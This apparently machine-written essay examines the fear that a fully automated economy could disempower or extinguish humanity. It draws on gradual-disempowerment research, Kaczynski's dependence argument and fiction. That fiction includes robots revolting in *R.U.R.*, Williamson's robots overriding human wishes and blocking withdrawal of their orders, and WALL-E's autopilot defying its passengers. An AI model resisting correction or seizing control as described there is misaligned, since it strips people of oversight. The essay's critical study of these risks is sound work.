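# The fear that a fully automated, work-free economy could end in human extinction or disempowerment

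## What is feared, and how it differs from unemployment and from a machine revolt

A fully automated, work-free economy is one in which machines do all the work and people live on what the machines produce. Many people hope for it because nobody would need a job in order to eat, and there might be plenty for everyone. Some futurists, philosophers and AI researchers fear that once people no longer do the work, they may also lose the means to steer the economy, repair it or get out of it. Humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of its future, even if no machine attacks anyone.

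Much of the recent academic discussion concerns gradual disempowerment, the thesis that human influence could erode step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in economies, cultures and states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the thesis and traces one strand of it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a slow disaster in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or core values.

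### What the terms mean

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every economically valuable task better or more cheaply than people. This goes far beyond everyday automation, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, defines as using technology to perform tasks with reduced or no human involvement. A dishwasher meets the everyday definition. Under full automation, hiring a person would not make commercial sense for any task, from surgery to choosing a factory site.

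A work-free economy needs no human labour to produce what people consume, though people might still paint, teach their children or sell each other pots. Advances in automation might not make an economy work-free, because a country could insist on human judges long after machines could do the job more cheaply. In a work-free economy, wages would no longer support anyone, so people would need some other income. One common proposal is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement. Another is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in productive assets and the income from it.

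Dependence means relying on a system that people could not stop using without grave harm. A city depends on its water pumps, but a commuter does not depend on a navigation app, because they could go back to a paper map.

The central term is disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The disempowerment is relative if people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of the economy and of decisions. It becomes absolute when they can no longer command enough resources or influence to secure even basic needs, though the economy around them may be enormously rich.

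A person could be rich and disempowered at once. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP in today's United States. Suppose, with invented growth figures, that full automation makes the economy a hundred times larger and household spending ten times larger. An American worker would be ten times richer, but household spending would have fallen to 7 per cent of the economy. The other 93 per cent would go to something else, perhaps to building computers for purposes she could not follow. If she objected to a data centre being built near her home, she would have less leverage than before, because her spending would be a tenth of its former share of the economy and she would have no job from which to strike.

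Extinction, which is simpler to define, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this definition strictly. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count as extinction, and a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct until its last member died.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2002 paper applies the idea to a single life, where the "terminal" outcomes include death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison, though the prisoner may be warm, fed and healthy at ninety. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines the risk for the species as a threat of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. The definition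 includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

Sienicki and Sienicki think a rich but powerless humanity can belong in this class if the loss of influence is permanent, with no realistic way to reverse it. They also concede that the classification involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Somebody who thinks a good life consists of health, friends and freedom from want may see little wrong with the life of the woman by the sea. Most people alive today also have almost no individual say over the world economy. The best reply is probably that they have a collective say, because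 firms need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers, and that this still lets them undo mistakes.

Handing tasks to machines does not by itself make people powerless. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people keep meaningful agency as long as they can use their institutions to shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangement, even if they do not supervise every step or understand every component. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, with a framework for how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. A work-free economy could therefore in principle leave people in charge, but the fear is that they would not stay in charge.

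### Why this is more than unemployment

Technological unemployment is the familiar worry. A machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose their jobs, and some never find work as good. The harm can be severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that past periods of adjustment brought significant hardship for displaced workers, and that strong gains in real wages came for many only in the longer term. But the economy still needed people throughout. When weavers lost their work to a machine, the bakers, clerks and soldiers around them still spent wages, paid taxes and could threaten to strike.

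Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how people benefit from being needed. A customer in a rich country can count on buying one because a long chain of farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them working for their own gain, keeps up the supply. They serve the customer because the customer has money, which comes mainly from doing useful work for others. This is an example of implicit alignment, the tendency of economies and states to serve people because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because it requires little goodwill.

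Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so the economy still needed workers. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over that judgement too, leaving displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would then tend towards zero. It has stayed around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, so there is no modern precedent to show what such a fall would do, or to support the fear of it.

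The two worries are easiest to tell apart by what would fix them. A generous universal basic income would replace much of the income that people lose to unemployment, but it would not change the situation of the woman by the sea.

### Why this is not a machine revolt

The other neighbouring idea is AI takeover, which Bales defines in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe scenarios of this kind would require AI systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Worries about the propensity centre mostly on failures of AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators or users intend.

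The fear about a work-free economy can do without the harmful propensity. A firm wants lower costs, a ministry wants faster decisions, a lonely man wants company in the evenings, and the machines give each of them what they asked for. Kulveit and colleagues' point is that a society can drift away from human interests even while every single AI system follows its local instructions. If they are right, engineers could solve alignment in the narrow sense, remove the main reason to expect a revolt, and still leave this problem standing. (Well-aligned machines might help people notice the drift and resist it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.)

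The 2026 report draws the same distinction in a footnote, between active and passive loss of control. In the passive kind, broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. Its 2025 predecessor noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study, and that the paths from either kind to catastrophe had been described only in broad outline. Much of the case for this fear consists of reasoning about incentives, and the evidence for individual steps is uneven.

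The fear of a work-free economy overlaps with the fear of a machine revolt. Bales, as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get the things they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination sounds like a revolt, but disenfranchisement could also result from a long and peaceful handover. A society that depended on its machines would also be easier for a hostile system to capture, so somebody who worries about takeover has reason to care about dependence too. The two fears differ in how people lose power. In a takeover the machines seize it, while in a work-free economy people could give it up gradually, usually for good reasons.

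### Six routes, and the gap before extinction

Those who hold the fear do not all hold it for the same reason. Six separate routes recur:

1. People come to depend on machines that they cannot switch off without grave harm, so that nobody can correct a fault or a bad turn.
2. Human skill, knowledge and judgement decay through disuse once machines do the work, a process called enfeeblement, until people can neither replace the machines nor tell whether they are working well.
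3. Machines, or the firms that run them, outbid people for land, energy and food, while human work earns less than a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive.
4. A government that gets its revenue and its security from machines has less need of its people, who lose the leverage that once made rulers heed them.
5. Competing firms and governments each hand more decisions to machines for sensible reasons of their own, and society drifts to a place that nobody chose.
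6. People with nothing they need to do lose their sense of purpose and have too few children to replace themselves.

Most of these scenarios stop short of extinction. People without political leverage in a drifting society are disempowered but alive, and an argument that they will die out needs a further step in which they lose food or breathable air. Dependence and enfeeblement would lead to extinction only through a breakdown that reached everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki stress how demanding this condition is, since human populations live far apart, rely on infrastructure to very different degrees and may be able to adapt. Being priced out comes closer to extinction, because people who cannot get food die, but public provision and charity would also have to fail everywhere. Falling births could end the species without any disaster, but only if they stayed below replacement in every surviving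 group for many generations.

Kulveit and colleagues link disempowerment to extinction with an argument about resources. People need a substantial share of the world's land, energy and materials to flourish, and if they permanently lost their influence everywhere, they could not defend their claim to it. This explains how extinction could follow but does not establish that it would, because keeping people alive might take only a tiny part of a vastly larger economy's resources, and whoever or whatever was in charge might choose to provide it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, is much more definite about both the likelihood and the physical causes. Critch's personal estimate was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Critch thought the last deaths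 would most likely come between 2040 and 2050.

A piece of bookkeeping from Sienicki and Sienicki keeps the two outcomes apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, let E be any existential outcome (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and let Q be the chance of avoiding all of these if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

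The first term covers disasters from which humanity does not recover. The second covers futures without a disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of influence in a prosperous world, and it includes much of what people fear about a work-free economy. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for either term, but they argue that anyone who leaves out the second must explicitly assume that it is zero. A risk estimate that counts only disasters leaves it out.

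### Two questions to judge apart

All of this depends on full automation happening, and whether it will happen is a separate question from what would follow if it did. The 2026 report traces much of the disagreement among economists about future wages and jobs to the first question, that is, to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cost-effectively than people, and to whether new kinds of work will appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair, but it bears only on whether full automation will happen.

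People can easily confuse evidence about whether full automation will happen with evidence about whether humans would lose control if it did. A machine that outperforms surgeons makes full automation more likely, but it has almost no bearing on whether voters and parliaments would keep control afterwards. The two probabilities also multiply, so someone who sees a 50% chance of full automation, and a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment if it happens, should put the chance of both at 5%.

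Some of these routes start before the economy is fully automated. Doctors can lose a skill to a machine that does only one part of their job, and a country can come to depend on automated systems while most of its citizens still go to work. But being priced out and losing political leverage require nearly complete automation, because as long as some important task needs people, they can charge for it or refuse to do it. Doubts about whether automation will ever get that far therefore weaken these two routes far more than the others.

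## How fiction and futurist scenarios depict a society run by machines

Novelists and playwrights explored most of these routes long before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, and many people who hold the fear probably first met it in a story. The stories differ in what goes wrong. In some the machines break down, while in others they keep working perfectly and the people decay. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote a series in which depending on machines turns out rather well.

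### Machines as successors: Samuel Butler

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, signed "Cellarius", applied the theory of evolution to machinery less than four years after Darwin had published the theory.

Butler begins by observing that machines have ancestors. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People act on machines as natural selection acts on animals, by keeping and improving the useful ones. They also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. Eventually people would become the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

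Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their horses, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, with machines in the place of the state. But Butler also saw that the machines would need people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was remote, but he noticed that people had every interest in bringing it closer and that machines were already helping to make machines. After that day, the comparison with horses is less comforting, because farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors.

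The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler adds, the objection proves that the servitude has already begun. That is clever but too quick, because it treats unwillingness as inability, and somebody who refuses to give up the railway may simply like the railway. (Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, published a more careful version of the thought in 1995.)

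In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor in an imaginary country writes a book that persuades his fellow citizens that machines will supplant them. They outlaw invention and scrap every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reach "after a series of compromises". The professor argues that if humanity were left naked on a desert island without any machines, including knives and clothes, and without machine-made food or any knowledge of mechanics, it would be extinct within six weeks (chapter 24 in the Standard Ebooks edition).

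He is probably right, but his experiment removes tools, knowledge and food all at once. It shows that people need some technology to live, which was as true in the Stone Age as in 1872. It gives little evidence about whether they could live without the newest and most independent machines, and Butler's plot suggests that they could. The Erewhonians give up nearly three centuries of invention and carry on, though a civil war over whether to do so kills half of them.

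It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a preface to *Erewhon*, he rejected some reviewers' assumption that the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd, but that hardly shows he meant them as a forecast.

### Breakdown: "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) depicts the most detailed collapse in this literature. Forster wrote the story to rebut H. G. Wells's technocratic future in *When the Sleeper Wakes*, according to Joshua Glenn's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019), so he had a reason to make the future he imagined fail.

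In the story, nearly everyone lives underground, alone in a small hexagonal room with buttons for food, music, a bath and conversation. A single global system, the Machine, supplies all of it. People seldom move. When a man boarding an air-ship drops his book, he feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him instead of picking it up. The authorities examine babies at birth and kill those likely to grow strong, because a strong person would be unhappy in a room.

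Forster sets up the disaster well before anything breaks. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each successor has mastered only a portion, and the better someone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. The authorities then abolish the respirators people need to breathe on the surface, and hardly anyone minds because few want to go there.

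In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil the music, and Vashti, the lecturer at the centre of the story, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which runs the system that repairs all the others. The committee promises to fix the problem shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts personal complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. After a while she stops hearing the sighs as a fault, and other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way.

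In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the machine that keeps people alive begins to fail. Beds stop appearing all over the world, and nobody can get used to going without sleep. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the machine, itself needs repair. Light and air deteriorate, and people in Sumatra are asked to learn about the central power station, which is in France. Communication stops without warning, the power fails, and the people in the protagonist Vashti's city suffocate in the tunnels or die when an air-ship crashes through the roof.

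The strongest part of this chain is Forster's account of complaints. Faults go unrepaired because a committee passes messages round in a circle and people get used to each small loss, as they would to a dripping tap, before the next one comes. This explanation requires neither a villain nor stupidity. The engineering is less convincing, since one repair system maintains everything, including itself, and one power station serves both France and Sumatra.

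Even so, humanity survives at the end of the story. Vashti's son Kuno once climbed out through a ventilation shaft and met people living on the surface, and as he dies he tells her that they are still there, hiding in the mist and the ferns. Vashti expects some fool to restart the Machine tomorrow, but Kuno is sure they will never rebuild it.

### Births stop: *R.U.R.*

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and the play made "robot" an international word. His robots are artificial workers that a factory makes from a kind of living paste. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Its price has fallen from 10,000 dollars to 150 in fifteen years. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that in another ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will have to work. Alquist, the company's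 builder, answers that there was some virtue in toil, and Domin replies that people transforming the world cannot take such losses into account.

Ten years later, American workers have smashed robots, and people have armed the robots against the workers. Governments have bought robots as soldiers and used them to fight one war after another. A newspaper reports another week without a single recorded birth anywhere.

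No character in Čapek's *R.U.R.* can say for certain why women have stopped having children. Nana, the servant, blames the wrath of God. Dr Gall, the head of research, says that people have become superfluous, as if Nature had taken offence. Alquist gives the fullest answer, which appears in David Wyllie's longer English translation: the world has become a paradise where nobody needs to do anything except enjoy himself. None of them explains how uselessness would bring births to zero in every country at once, among the devout and the poor as well as the idle. As an argument about falling births, the play offers little more than a moral.

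Gall is much more convincing on why nobody stops the factory. The universities have petitioned for limits on production, warning that humanity will die out. The shareholders refuse, and the governments want more robots for their armies. Manufacturers are ordering "like mad". Gall says the public would stone anyone who proposed ending production altogether, because having robots do the work is so convenient. Each group has an ordinary reason to continue. In Wyllie's version, he adds that a halt would force people to go back to where they had been, unless it is already too late.

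Humanity in the play dies in a massacre. Gall has secretly made a few hundred robots more like people at the request of Domin's wife Helena, who pities them. Some of these come to hate their makers and lead the rest in a world revolt, sparing only Alquist, because he works with his hands. The play therefore contains two extinctions, a slow one that follows from comfort and a quick one that depends on somebody altering the robots. Audiences remember the quick one, and Čapek seems to have minded, since he replied to critics in 1923 or soon after that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted on Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* page).

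### Machines that never fail

American science fiction also imagined people declining while their machines kept working. In John W. Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), a time traveller visits Earth seven million years from now. The cities still run, and the machines repair themselves so well that nobody has needed to understand them for ages. The few remaining people are gentle, but they have lost their skills and no longer have the curiosity to relearn them. Before he leaves, the traveller sets the machines to work building one that will have the curiosity humans lost.

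In Campbell's account, reliable machines leave people ignorant of how they work, and that ignorance leads to indifference. The first step is easy to believe, since few drivers today could explain how a gearbox works. The second is doubtful, because people are often curious about things they don't need to know, such as dinosaurs. The decline also takes seven million years, whereas *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so it is almost no guide to the next few centuries.

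In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), sleek black robots arrive in a small American town with instructions to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They take the last instruction literally. They do all the driving because it is dangerous, put away kitchen knives and tobacco, and fit doors that people cannot open for themselves. The hero's daughter gives up the violin because the robots will always play better than she can. The robots treat unhappiness as a harm too, and operate on the brains of people who are unhappy. The inventor who built them tries to destroy the distant centre that controls them all, but he fails, and after surgery he remembers his life's work as a delusion.

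Nobody in Williamson's town starves or falls ill, yet the story is one of the bleakest here. It also fits least well with the fear that automation could harm people even if no machine misbehaves. Its robots follow an instruction that nobody would have given after thinking it through, and they prevent anyone from withdrawing it. Today's researchers would call that a failure of AI alignment. The plot depends on the inventor not having told the robots to stop when people asked them to.

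The film *WALL-E* (2008) is a comedy about similar material. A giant retailer has buried the Earth in rubbish and sent its customers into space on what was meant to be a five-year cruise. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still aboard, lying in floating chairs in front of screens while robots bring them meals in cups. They are too heavy and weak-boned to walk easily. The discovery of a plant means they could go home, but the ship's autopilot still follows a secret order from a long-dead executive never to return. The captain gets to his feet, switches off the autopilot by hand and takes everyone back to Earth to farm.

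The passengers in *WALL-E* recover easily from seven centuries of helplessness, taking about a day to rebel and not much longer to learn to farm. The people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" cannot even pick up a book. Both outcomes follow from how much decay was written into each work, and neither the film nor the story gives a reason to prefer one amount to the other.

### The same machines with different owners

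In Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), the danger comes from who owns the machines. Manna is a program that manages a fast-food restaurant by telling the staff what to do, step by step, through headsets. It works well enough that other companies adopt it. As robots gain vision, they replace these workers, and most Americans become unemployable and end up in cramped welfare blocks. They are safe and have enough to eat, but they have almost no hope of leaving, and the water contains a contraceptive, evidently because the few who own the machines want the rest to die out.

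Two visitors then take the narrator to Australia, where a society with much the same technology shares the output among all its members. He gets in because his father bought stock in the project years before. The arrangement resembles universal basic capital, and Brain's point is that the same kind of robots can produce either society, depending on who owns the shares.

This thought experiment is tidier than most because it changes who owns the technology while keeping the technology roughly constant. But the Australians also accept computer implants in their nervous systems and give up most of their privacy, which many readers would count as another kind of dependence. The contraceptive in the water does not follow from unemployment, because somebody had to decide to put it there. An owner who can afford to house and feed millions might just as well let them have children. Brain's America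 therefore goes from absolute disempowerment to slow extinction only because someone malicious chooses it.

Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are set in a society already run by machines, the point at which many of the other stories end. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and the artificial worlds. Nobody needs to work and there is no money. People spend their time on games, love affairs, mountaineering and study, and they are mostly happy. They can also leave, as a whole faction does when the Culture goes to war.

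The humans of the Culture live splendidly but are at least relatively disempowered, with little control over their society. Banks knew this, and the hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the machines manoeuvre a champion player into bringing down an empire without telling him their purpose. The arrangement stays benign because the Minds like people and enjoy having them around. If the Minds changed their attitude, the humans would have nothing to bargain with. Many readers find the Culture attractive, which does not refute the fear but may show that losing control matters less to them than they supposed.

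### The hammer factory

Recent writers who take the fear seriously tend to start from an ordinary business rather than a grand machine of this sort. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026, asks readers to imagine that they run Hammer Co., which employs some people to shape hammer heads and fit handles, and others to manage supplies, sales and accounts. A technology company brings out Hammer Bots, which work all night, make no mistakes and cost far less than the staff, along with AI agents that can run the office. The owner doesn't want to fire anyone, because she has known their families for years.

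Then a competitor buys the bots. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so Hammer Co. buys them too to avoid going out of business. CBS News then extends the scenario to every company and every job. Fewer and fewer people work, they leave more of the decisions to AI, and eventually no human remembers the finer points of making a hammer or knows how to fix things when they break.

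The competitor in this account wants to sell hammers, the customers want to save money, and the owner wants to keep her firm in business. None of them intends any harm. Jay Chooi, the founder of a company that tracks robotics, told CBS News that AI could take over the world just by continuing to do what it is supposed to do. Čapek described the same mechanism a century earlier. The business manager in his play says that factories will "go pop like chestnuts" unless they buy robots at once to lower their costs.

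The scenario is more believable than the stories because its first half has happened many times on a smaller scale, as firms adopted cheaper machines because their rivals had. Extending it from a single factory to the whole economy requires several more conditions. The bots must be better at every task, including new ones. Customers must go on ignoring who made the product, even for teaching or nursing. No government may tax the bots or require human staff, and no group of firms may agree to keep some human workers. CBS News assumes "normal free-market incentives", which is fair for hammers but a large assumption about a society in which nearly every voter has just lost a job.

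The parable of the factory also doesn't specify who buys the hammers. If every firm dismisses its workers, they stop being customers, and the pressure to make cheap hammers weakens. The chain can continue only if somebody else spends instead, such as the owners, the state (which might hand the money out) or other automated firms. These alternatives lead to very different societies.

### What the plots leave out

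In most of these stories, society depends on one machine, or at least on one system under one control. Forster has the Machine, Williamson's robots are run from a distant command centre, and the passengers in *WALL-E* share a single ship. This makes for good storytelling because one failure can end everything, but it settles the outcome in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world depended on ten separate systems, each with a one in ten chance of breaking down fatally in a given century. If the breakdowns were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion. With a single system, it would be one in ten. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because separate countries may buy the same chips or run the same software, so a single fault can affect them all. How much they share could be measured.

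The populations are just as uniform. Forster writes that people were almost exactly alike all over the world, and Čapek's women stop having children everywhere within the same few years. These futures have no Amish farmers, monasteries, or regions that stayed out of the system because they were too poor or too proud to join. Yet the survival of one such group would prevent extinction. Forster partly acknowledges this by including people who live outside the Machine, among the ferns.

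Political resistance appears in these stories but seldom succeeds. In Forster's city, Kuno dissents, and the bones of people who took part in a Great Rebellion lie around the exits. In Čapek's play, American workers revolt and universities petition. Both writers let the resistance fail in a sentence or two. In *Erewhon*, however, the opponents of machinery win after a war and some haggling over the cutoff date for banned inventions, and Butler treats the result as comedy. A thirty-year parliamentary debate over a bill to keep hand-operated water pumps would make a dull play, but societies often deal with such risks this way, sometimes too late and sometimes in time.

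A story can still show that each step in a chain of events could lead to the next without a contradiction or a miracle. Forster describes a believable way in which people might fail to repair a machine on which their lives depend. His story answers the claim that this could never happen, and it turns a vague unease into specific steps that readers can dispute one at a time. Čapek's play, by contrast, gives no mechanism for the missing births, so it does not show that idleness could end reproduction.

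A story cannot show that the events it describes are likely, because its author chooses the premises and the ending, partly for effect. Detail makes a story feel more probable, even though every added step makes it less probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The collapse in Forster's story requires people to abandon the surface, knowledge to split into fragments, users to put up with faults, the repair system to fail and every region to lack a spare. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, which is generous, all five would have about a 33 per cent chance of happening.

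Many more novels show machine-run societies going wrong than muddling through, but this reflects what makes a good novel, not how likely each outcome is. For the same reason, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are no evidence that all will be well. Admirers of E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" sometimes point out that it predicted video calls and people who prefer screens to company, which was remarkable in 1909. It also predicted a world full of air-ships and a state that rations euthanasia. Even a correct prediction about technology is weak support for a prediction about the end of civilisation. Using the story as evidence would require checking each step in its account of collapse against real cases, for example by testing whether people who rely on an automatic system still notice when it goes wrong.

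## Depending on machines that cannot be switched off

In 1995, a manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski argued step by step for an idea Butler had suggested, that people could no longer get rid of their machines. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, had killed three people and wounded many others with home-made bombs over 17 years. The New York Times and The Washington Post jointly published the manifesto under the threat of further bombs. His brother recognised the ideas in it and told the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in 1996.

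The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage of the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which names Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it there and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000. Joy condemned Kaczynski's actions as murderous and "criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. But Joy saw some merit in the passage's reasoning, and thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer it.

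Joy made the dependence argument famous but did little to defend it. His main worry was technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, molecule-sized machines and robots, because one robot can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. In March 2000 The Register was already complaining, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, that sensationalists had focused on the Kaczynski extract and ignored the rest.

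### The argument in steps

Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, which amounts to full automation. Either people then let the machines make their own decisions, or they keep control. For the first case he argues roughly as follows:

1. Machines make decisions that bring better results than human decisions do.
2. For that reason, people let machines make more and more of their decisions.
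3. The decisions needed to keep society running eventually become so complex that people cannot make them intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
5. The machines are therefore in effective control.

Kaczynski thought people would drift into this position through a series of sensible decisions, rather than surrender control deliberately or lose it in a revolt. He refused to guess what the machines would do once in control, and wrote only that humanity would be at their mercy. So even if every step holds, his argument establishes only disempowerment, and extinction would require a further argument.

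In the second case, only a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems, though ordinary people may still control their own cars and computers. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work. Kaczynski imagines that a ruthless elite might kill everyone else, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep people healthy, give them hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied, so that they lived like domestic animals. The species survives in all three versions because the elite does. Whether rulers would treat people this way once they no longer needed them is a political question that has little to do with whether the machines can be switched off.

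### Do better decisions lead people to delegate?

If the economy is fully automated, Kaczynski's first premise is almost certainly true, at least for tasks with a clear goal. But a decision is only better or worse in relation to some goal. Although a program might find the cheapest way to supply a region with electricity, cost alone cannot settle whether a remote village should keep a power line that loses money. That also depends on how much the village matters, which somebody has to decide. Kaczynski does not distinguish between choosing goals and choosing how to achieve them, and his premise is much harder to accept for choosing goals.

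There is good evidence for the second premise. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated in the filing for its stock market debut that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. It added that each new version directly speeds up development of the next. Anthropic is delegating on a large scale even though its staff worry about losing control of AI more than most people do. But engineers who write very little of the code can still choose what to build and reject what they get.

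Competition can push delegation further than anyone would like. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives only his own views. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow such a firm down, they have a strong incentive to give up control. Faster decisions might be enough to create that incentive, even if the machines' decisions are no better.

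People sometimes turn down a better result because they care who decides. A defendant might prefer a jury to a more accurate computer, and citizens might prefer an incompetent elected official to an efficient one they could never dismiss. The second premise therefore describes a strong tendency with exceptions, and the exceptions are mostly in courts, elections and war, the areas that matter most for control.

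### From dependence to loss of control

The third premise is already partly true. Nobody could run a national power grid alone or explain every part of a modern bank. People manage because knowledge is spread among many specialists and users can often judge a system without understanding it. For example, a woman who knows nothing about sewage treatment can still notice that the river smells, complain to her council and vote against the councillors.

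This kind of check works badly when harm is slow or hidden. A pension fund can look healthy for thirty years and then turn out to be empty. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, although "there are still clouds and trees and cats". If Harari is right, people might not notice a problem until it was too late to fix. But this is a forecast, and machines that can run a complicated system may also be able to explain it or build a simpler one.

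The fourth premise describes a situation that people have lived with for generations. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser helps grow food for roughly half the world's population, so closing every fertiliser plant next month would cause famine. Turning off the electricity grid for good would also kill a great many people. Yet people remain in charge of both industries. Governments tax power companies, inspect fertiliser plants, limit their pollution and sometimes close them.

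People seldom need to switch off a whole system at once. In 2012 Britain got around 40 per cent of its electricity from coal, and shutting every coal station that winter would have been a disaster. Yet the last one closed in 2024 without causing blackouts. Kaczynski's premise conflates two claims, that people cannot turn the machines off immediately and that they can never replace them, but people would be trapped only if the second were true.

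Another reason is that the dependence is mutual. The engineers in a power station need customers to pay them, farmers to feed them and police to protect them. If they threatened to cut off the power to get their way, the country could threaten to withhold these things in return. An automated power station that robots repaired and guarded, with fuel from automated mines, would need much less from the public. Full automation would remove this mutual dependence, so the comparison with today's grid is less reassuring than it first looks.

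People can depend on something without being controlled by it, even if the dependence is one-sided. A patient on a ventilator will die if it stops, but the ventilator does not control him. The doctor who sets the dial has some power over him, and would have much more if no other doctor could adjust it and no court could give her orders. Dependence becomes loss of control only if whatever people depend on makes choices that affect them, and they can neither overrule those choices nor gradually move to something else.

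A work-free economy might meet both conditions. Suppose AI systems set the prices, ran the farms and designed their own successors, and the only alternative to one such system was another much like it. People could still vote to change course, but they would have to rely on the machines to work out what the change would cost and to carry it out. Kaczynski's five steps don't show that things would reach this point, though. He assumes that people would go on delegating until nobody was left who could check the results, and that they would keep no way to reverse the delegation.

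### When everything stops at once

A separate danger is that the machines break down. When machines are in effective control, they keep working, perhaps very well, and people suffer because they cannot change what the machines do. The worst kind of breakdown is a common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables many systems at once, including their intended backups. The city in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" has this weakness.

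Smaller common-mode failures happen fairly often. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand.

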